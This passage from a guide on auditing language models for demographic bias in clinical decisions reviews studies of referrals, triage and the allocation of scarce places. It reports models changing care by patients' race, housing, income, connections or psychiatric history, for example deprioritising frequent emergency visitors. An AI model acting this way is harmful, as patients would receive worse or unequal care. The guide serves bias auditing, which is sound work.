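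Each added attribute multiplies the number of answers needed. Testing all 896 combinations, with 100 cases and five runs, would take 448,000 answers from each model. Hospitals may be able to afford that, but a sentence that lists eight facts about a patient's identity doesn't resemble a real note, and the model may react to the list itself. Crossing two or three attributes at a time is usually better. With five yes-or-no attributes, a carefully chosen half of the 32 versions is enough to estimate the effect of every attribute and every pair, provided that combinations of three or more have no effect of their own. Gandhi and Balas also used a factorial design, which the section "Deciding whether a difference is unfair" covers.

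Many studies use combined labels without the comparisons needed to interpret them. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 100 invented cases of digestive illness, each in 33 labeled versions and one without a label. The models answered four questions about each version, giving 136,000 answers in total. The clearest differences were in referrals to mental health care.

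| Label | Odds of a mental health referral, relative to no label |
| --- | --- |
| Black and unhoused | 1.63 |
| Black transgender woman | 1.50 |
| Low income | 1.49 |
| Unemployed | 1.48 |
| Black transgender man | 1.44 |

The figure for Black unhoused patients is the highest of these, but its interval (1.33 to 1.99) includes all the other figures. Unhoused patients of every race had significantly higher odds, which suggests that housing matters more than its combination with race. The researchers compared each label with the unlabeled case and did not test for interactions. They acknowledge that a factorial design might uncover patterns they could not find with their labels. They also asked each question only once per version, so they did not measure how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

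*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a 2019 language model that was trained on hospital notes and fills in missing words. The audit inserted all eight combinations of its race and sex categories into 98 sentences from real notes and measured how likely the model was to choose words such as "agreed" or "refused". The model was less likely to choose "requested" or "agreed" for a Black man or a Black woman than for a White man. Since the effect appears for both sexes, race alone may explain it.

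Soetan compared each group with White men and did not test for interaction, although the design would have allowed it. The word "presented" reached significance for Black women but not for Black men. This doesn't show an effect specific to Black women, because the two results may barely differ, and the first had a p-value of exactly 0.050. The samples were also small. The statistics for the word "agitated" imply about nine sentences per comparison. The paper reports 32 significant findings in one place and 17 in another, so readers should treat its percentages with caution.

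*Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* uses "interaction" more loosely, to describe how gender relates to 13 other determinants. The researchers removed signs of gender from 958 French patient records and asked nine models to guess whether each patient was a man or a woman. The models tended to guess "male" for retired people and manual workers, and "female" for students and homemakers. The statistical tests took one determinant at a time, so they measured associations with gender. A test of interaction would have checked, for instance, whether the models' guess for a retired nurse differed from what the separate associations for "retired" and "nurse" would predict. The study also didn't examine whether these guesses changed anyone's care.

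Outside medicine, Boufaied and colleagues tested six models on questions that combine race with gender or with social class. When the text contained enough information to answer, the models were more accurate on race and class questions if the answer matched the stereotype. On race and gender questions, five of the six were more accurate if the answer went against the stereotype. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a model treats every combination of disadvantages worse.

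The audit of Chinese models by Liu, Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing interaction in medicine, since it covered every combination of its five attributes. The models recommended referring patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often if they were uninsured, 1.1 points more often if they belonged to an ethnic minority, and 0.8 points more often if their income was low. The researchers suggest that the referrals for uninsured patients may amount to refusing treatment.

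The researchers analyzed the five attributes one at a time and reported no interactions in the main text. If the effects of being uninsured, having a low income and belonging to an ethnic minority add up, the models should refer a patient with all three attributes 6.4 points more often than an insured, high-income Han patient. The models' existing answers include thousands about each kind of patient, so the researchers could check this prediction without running any more prompts.

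## Deciding whether a difference is unfair

Auditors of language models usually reach a verdict of bias by this argument:

1. The attribute has no bearing on the right answer.
2. The model's answer changed with the attribute by more than the noise floor.
3. So the model is biased.

Rerunning the model can show that a difference is not noise, but deciding whether the attribute is relevant to the task takes a medical judgment and sometimes a judgment about justice. Auditors often assume the attribute is irrelevant, although that is false for many combinations of attribute and task.

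### When an attribute matters

A patient's housing has no effect on how to read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. If adding "homeless" to the patient's description changes a model's reading of the same ECG, the model has made a mistake. Housing does matter for the discharge plan, because home nursing won't work for someone without a home. A model that gives housed and unhoused patients the same plan has therefore failed the unhoused patients.

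Limited literacy should change how a model words the instructions for a drug, but usually not which drug it recommends. A disability can change how a clinician carries out an examination. A woman who can't climb onto an examination table needs a lower table or help from staff, and she needs the examination as much as anyone else.

The table gives examples for a general hospital. Local clinicians and patients should correct it before an auditor relies on it.

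| Attribute | Reading a test | Examining and diagnosing | Choosing treatment | Planning the discharge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homelessness | Same | Consider exposure to cold and tuberculosis | Ask where the patient can store insulin | Find a place to recover |
| Limited literacy | Same | Ask questions aloud, not on a form | Usually the same drug | Use short sentences and pictures |
| Difficulty walking | Same | Provide a lower table or help | Usually the same drug | Arrange transport and equipment |
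| Low income | Same | Same | Offer a cheaper drug that works as well | Check that the patient can pay for prescriptions |
| Race | Same formula for kidney function, but allow for oximeter errors on dark skin | Know how rashes look on dark skin | Usually the same drug | Same |
| Sexual orientation | Same | Same for most complaints | Base HIV prevention on behavior, not the label | Ask whom the patient wants involved |

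For cells marked "same" in the table, any change beyond noise counts against the model. For the other cells, someone has to judge whether the model made the right change.

Judging what care a patient needs should be separate from working out how the patient can pay for it. Omar and colleagues found that models recommended fewer CT and MRI scans for poorer patients. If a doctor knows that a patient can't pay for a scan, that is a reason to look for funding or an equally good cheaper test. It doesn't change the patient's medical need for the scan, and a model that leaves the scan out hides that need from the doctor.

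Some audits treat medically useful facts as irrelevant. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) varies whether the patient left a hospital within the past two weeks, smokes daily and sometimes takes drugs, or lives over an hour away and arrived late. A triage nurse should take several of these facts into account. A recently discharged patient may have an infected wound or a blood clot, and a delay matters in a stroke because clot-dissolving drugs work only in the first hours. If such a description changes the urgency level, the auditor must work out how much of the change the medical facts justify before calling the rest bias.

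A fact can also be irrelevant to one decision and the basis of another. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) tests models on two kinds of priority list. In its housing records from St. Louis, homeless households get priority according to a vulnerability score, while in its emergency records a nurse sets priority by medical urgency. Hardship should move a family up the housing list, but it doesn't by itself make a sprained ankle more urgent. Raths (2026), in *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine*, describes a San Francisco hospital that uses AI to find and address patients' social needs. An audit that required identical output for housed and unhoused patients would fail that system for identifying housing needs, which is part of its purpose.

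The mental health recommendations in the audits by Omar and colleagues are harder to judge. GPT-5 recommended screening for every patient with certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whatever the complaint. This could be justified because depression is more common on average in these groups and screening requires only a short questionnaire. But a group average doesn't explain why a particular patient has back pain.

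The rule's harm depends on what it leads to. If staff add a questionnaire to the usual care, the main harm is that the patient learns the hospital regards their orientation as a symptom. If a referral replaces or delays the back examination, the harm could be serious. If screening is worthwhile for people with back pain, the hospital should offer it to all of them, or to those with a relevant history, so a rule that depends only on the label is hard to justify even when it does little harm.

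*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on some prompts in which LGBTQIA+ identity mattered to the patient's care and others in which it didn't. Medically trained reviewers found that all four models gave some inappropriate answers.

### Two opposite failures

A model can go wrong by using a patient's identity where it is irrelevant or by ignoring social circumstances that matter. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, found both failures when they reviewed answers from Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical language model. The model also sometimes accepted a prejudiced assumption in the question. They then assembled seven sets of questions, with 4,619 examples in total, designed to provoke such failures.

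Two of the sets contain pairs of questions that differ only in the patient's description or situation. For each pair, raters say whether the ideal answers differ, whether the model's answers differ, and whether the model's answers show bias. Raters therefore have to judge case by case whether the difference between the patients should affect the answer. For example, a calculation of kidney function should give the same result for every racial group, but the most likely cause of a fever can depend on which country the patient is in.

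| | Model's answers are the same | Model's answers differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal answers are the same | No sign of bias | The model used an irrelevant attribute |
| Ideal answers differ | The model ignored a relevant circumstance | Someone must check that the model made the right change |

An audit that only counts changed answers treats the whole right-hand column as bias and the whole left-hand column as fair.

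Physicians reported bias in 12.7% of the hand-written pairs and health equity specialists in 18.3%, though the intervals around these figures overlap. The equity specialists were more likely to say that the ideal answers should differ. When raters thought the ideal answers should be the same, they reported more bias if the model's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the bias they reported had no clear relation to whether the model's answers did. The method thus seems better at detecting when a model uses identity where it is irrelevant than when it neglects relevant circumstances, and Pfohl and colleagues say it needs more work to detect such neglect.

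Human raters also miss errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and White patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity specialists marked the answer as biased. Most raters didn't object when the model recommended old kidney formulas that include a multiplier for race. Raters typically spent just over a minute on each item, which may be too little time to check a medical claim.

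Later question sets use the same paired design. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, FairMedQA turned 801 cases into 4,806 pairs of questions and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups in 12 models. *FairMedQA* (2025) reports that neutral wording made no significant difference to GPT-4.1's answers, but switching between White and Black, high and low income, or male and female did. Questions with one correct answer don't need raters, but they can't cover tasks such as discharge planning, where good answers vary.

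*MEDEQUALQA* (2025) adds that auditors should examine how both a model's reasoning and its final answer change with the patient's description, since the reasoning can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the answer. For example, a model might recommend a blood test for both a housed and a homeless patient, but cite symptoms for the housed patient and suspected drug use for the homeless one.

### Choosing a standard

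An auditor who says that a change made an answer worse needs a standard to judge it by.

| Standard | Best suited to | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answer without a label | Tasks where the attribute is irrelevant | That answer may be wrong, or assume a patient with a home and money |
| A physician's judgment | Tasks with several good answers, such as discharge plans | Physicians disagree, and may share the bias under test |
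| A clinical guideline | Questions with a settled answer | It may not mention social circumstances, or may itself contain a bad rule |
| The patient's later outcome | Triage and prediction | The outcome depends partly on the care the patient received |

Most counterfactual audits use the model's unlabeled answer as the baseline because this requires no extra work. An invented example shows how this can mislead. A model writes discharge plans for 100 patients, first without a label and then with the word "homeless", and 60 of the plans change. A panel of physicians decides that 70 plans needed changing. The model changed 45 of those, all sensibly, so it made 15 needless changes and missed 25 necessary ones.

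An audit that compares the model's plans with its unlabeled plans would find 60 apparent cases of bias, but 45 of them are good care. It would also miss the 25 patients whose plans still assume they have a home. A model that ignored the word "homeless" would pass this audit even though it would give 70 patients unsuitable plans.

The panel's judgments can also be biased. American clinicians tend to undertreat Black patients' pain, so an auditor who asked them whether a Black patient needed an opioid could end up measuring the model against the same bias the audit is looking for. One precaution is to tell the panel the patient's attribute only when it is relevant to the case.

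### A triage audit based on outcomes

Philip Jarrett and colleagues judged models by what later happened to real patients, according to *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), from UT Southwestern, the researchers' own institution. Using emergency records from Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts, the team paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They then asked three open-source models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. With neutral medical information, all three models did well above chance.

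*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes an audit that used pairs of patients in which only one patient later deteriorated. The researchers added a detail to that patient's summary, covering 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. They counted a change as harmful if the model had chosen that patient before the detail was added but chose the other one afterward.

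| Added detail | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Frequent emergency visits | Harmful changes in every model and dataset, in up to 9.4% of comparisons |
| Psychiatric history | Harmful changes in up to 9.5% of comparisons |
| Homelessness, age, substance use | Harmful changes |
| Race, language, insurance | No consistent harmful change |

The entry for homelessness, age and substance use comes from *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, which mentions them in its review of earlier work but gives no rates. An audit limited to race and insurance would have missed all the harmful changes.

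Wording also mattered. The researchers compared stigmatizing phrases, such as "17 visits in the past 12 months", with alternatives such as "established patient with multiple chronic conditions". In every comparison the stigmatizing version did more damage, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Random changes should affect both versions about equally, so this difference is better evidence than a rate such as 9.4%, part of which may be noise. But the two versions don't always state the same facts, so tone may not explain the whole difference.

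The outcome shows which patient should have gone first, but it doesn't prove that the model was wrong to use the detail. The audit added details to the cases of patients who would deteriorate, so any detail that lowers the model's estimate of risk will look harmful. Even "the symptoms have now stopped" would look harmful, though a doctor would rightly find it reassuring. To show that a model misjudges frequent visitors, an auditor would also have to check whether real frequent visitors deteriorate as often as others who seem equally ill.

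This objection is weaker for drug use. The team contrasted one stigmatizing phrase, "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", with "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy". A person who injected heroin that day is at risk of overdose and infection, so if the phrase lowers the patient's priority, the model is using a relevant fact wrongly.

Outcomes have other limits as a standard. Quick treatment may keep a patient from deteriorating, and the record will then suggest that the patient was never in danger. A homeless patient who was sent away and collapsed elsewhere may also appear to have done well. Even so, outcomes provide a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which facts matter. Alexander reports that results varied a lot between models and that the researchers want hospitals to test any triage model on their own past patients before using it.

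### Bias or redress

All the standards so far depend on there being a right answer. When two patients have an equal claim to a single place, there is no medically right answer, so whether it is unfair for a model to favor one of them is a moral question.

In October 2025, Gandhi and Balas had GPT-5 choose between two invented patients 30,618 times. The choices covered seven situations, such as allocating a place in a home monitoring program, an early specialist appointment or a grant from a hospital's foundation. The researchers told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The table shows how far each attribute moved a patient's chance of selection from 50% when the other patient differed only in that attribute.

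| Patient | Compared with | Change in chance of selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | White | +30.7 points |
| Black | White | +16.3 points |
| Asian | White | +12.8 points |
| Non-binary | Man | +10.0 points |
| Woman | Man | +6.8 points |
| Disheveled | Casually dressed | +3.8 points |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | −2.6 points |
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | −8.9 points |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | −16.1 points |
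| Major donor | Not a donor | −18.0 points |
| Friend of the institution's leaders | No connection | −19.4 points |
| High-status job | Hourly or service worker | −19.5 points |

Noise can't explain these results. When the researchers ran one prompt from each of the seven situations 30 times, the model made its usual choice 92.9% of the time. GPT-5 also favored whoever came first in the prompt, choosing them 76.6% of the time. The percentages in the table average over both positions.

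The argument for calling the pattern bias is that a White man loses the place to someone whose need is no greater, for a reason he can't influence. The researchers had told the model that need was equal, so need can't justify the choice. In the United States, a hospital that followed such advice would risk breaking the Section 1557 ban on racial discrimination, which protects patients of every race. The model also gave Indigenous patients nearly twice the advantage it gave Black patients. That weighting emerged from training without anyone deciding on it, and a rejected patient would have no one to ask for the reasons.

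The model's preferences could be seen as redress, because well-connected patients sometimes get better access to hospital care, while Black and Indigenous patients have often received worse care. Some ethicists hold that scarce help should go first to whoever is worst off overall, and Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that this view could justify some of the preferences. If two people have equal medical claims, past disadvantage seems a better reason for choosing between them than their order in a prompt.

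A related argument for preferring Black patients is that a score may understate their need. The cost-based score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied understated how ill Black patients were, so preferring them over other patients with the same score would have made selection more accurate. The argument doesn't apply to this audit, which stipulated equal need, and in practice a better measure of need would be a more precise remedy than a preference by race.

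The model's other choices fit the redress reading badly, and a hospital that wanted to favor disadvantaged patients would probably not choose this set of preferences. The model favored a service worker over an unemployed person and a 60-year-old over a 90-year-old, and people with only an acquaintance at the institution lost 6.8 points. The age result also doesn't match the view that younger people deserve priority because they have lived less, since a 30-year-old did about as well as a 60-year-old.

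Whether a difference is unfair also depends on the purpose of the decision. The penalty for a high-status job was largest in the scenario about financial support from the hospital's foundation. The model may have treated a banker as needing money less than a cleaner, and the prompt specified only that their *clinical* need was equal. Occupation is arguably relevant to financial support, but it isn't relevant to a home monitoring place.

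The case for calling the difference bias is stronger than the case against it for any system that a hospital would use. A hospital may decide to give disadvantaged patients priority, but it should say which patients get priority and how much, check the policy with its lawyers, and apply it consistently. A hidden preference inside a model meets none of these conditions, even if the hospital would have chosen some of its results.

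In the test, the model had to choose one patient and could not declare a tie, ask a person or suggest a lottery. Gandhi and Balas say this probably made small details into tiebreakers and exaggerated the effects. An auditor could repeat the test with a "no preference" option. If the model usually chose that option, the hospital could settle ties by lottery and avoid most of the problem.

### What to do after a finding

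Once an auditor has confirmed that a change exceeds the noise floor and is wrong for the task, the hospital must decide whether to keep using the model while it looks for a fix. If the error could keep someone out of the emergency department, the hospital should stop using the model for that decision. For a less dangerous fault, such as poorly worded instructions, having staff check the output in the meantime may be enough.

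The most reliable way to keep an irrelevant attribute from affecting a model's answer is to withhold it. Gandhi and Balas suggest limiting allocation models to clinically relevant inputs and removing facts such as donations. A hospital should decide what to withhold separately for each task. It can leave out the social history when it sends a model an ECG, then include it when it asks for a discharge plan. Removing housing status from every task would make the answers more uniform but the discharge plans worse. Names, addresses and phrasing can still reveal much of what the hospital removed.

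Another option is to tell the model to disregard irrelevant facts. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested this on six models with two invented epilepsy cases. In one, the model had to diagnose a patient with three episodes of shaking and loss of consciousness. In the other, it had to decide whether to change the treatment of a patient who had had a seizure despite taking medication. Each case had an affluent and a marginalized version with the same symptoms. The instruction told the model to imagine the irrelevant facts being different and to answer "after all irrelevant facts are removed". The researchers ran each prompt ten times per model and scored the 480 answers against clinical guidelines.

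The table shows how the percentage of correct answers changed when the researchers added the instruction.

| Model | Diagnosis, affluent patient | Diagnosis, marginalized patient | Treatment, affluent patient | Treatment, marginalized patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 70 → 80 | 0 → 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 → 100 | 30 → 0 | 100 → 70 | 20 → 60 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80 → 100 | 50 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 70 → 100 |
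| Grok 4.1 | 60 → 10 | 0 → 20 | 10 → 30 | 30 → 0 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 → 80 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 20 | 10 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 → 20 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| All six | 58 → 68 | 13 → 42 | 63 → 67 | 38 → 58 |

On average, the instruction reduced the gap in correct diagnoses from 45 percentage points to 27 and the gap in treatment from 25 to 8. But the diagnosis gap grew in three of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, where it rose from 70 points to 100. Much of the average improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, the diagnosis gap would have shrunk only from 40 points to 32. A hospital therefore can't assume that an instruction that reduces the gap in one model will do so in another.

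The gap alone may also fail to show whether a repair worked. Claude Opus 4.5 started with no gap in diagnosis because it was wrong every time. Grok's diagnosis gap nearly disappeared, mainly because its accuracy for the affluent patient fell from 60% to 10%. After any repair, the auditor should report each group's accuracy alongside the gap.

The evidence is also thin because each task had only one case, so the results may depend on those particular stories. With ten runs, a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 31%. The two versions of each case also differed in much more than money. The diagnosis case compared a male banker from Texas with an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes, so nobody can tell whether the models responded to her sex, origin, immigration status, appearance or poverty.

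Some of those facts may be relevant to the diagnosis. Doctors diagnose functional seizures more often in women. These seizures resemble epilepsy but don't come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. A tapeworm infection of the brain is a common cause of epilepsy in parts of Latin America, though a normal scan makes it less likely. Neither fact justifies a fall in correct answers from 58% to 13%, but both show that the instruction leaves the hardest step, deciding which facts to disregard, to the model.

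An instruction of this kind could therefore cause the opposite failure. A model told to disregard poverty when it diagnoses seizures might also disregard it when a patient can't pay for the epilepsy drug. Bhansali and colleagues didn't test this, since they treated the social details as irrelevant in both of their cases. Before adopting such an instruction, a hospital should also test it on cases where a social fact should change the answer, such as a homeless patient who needs insulin. If the model no longer mentions where to keep the insulin, the hospital should drop the instruction and instead withhold from each task only the social facts that are irrelevant to it.
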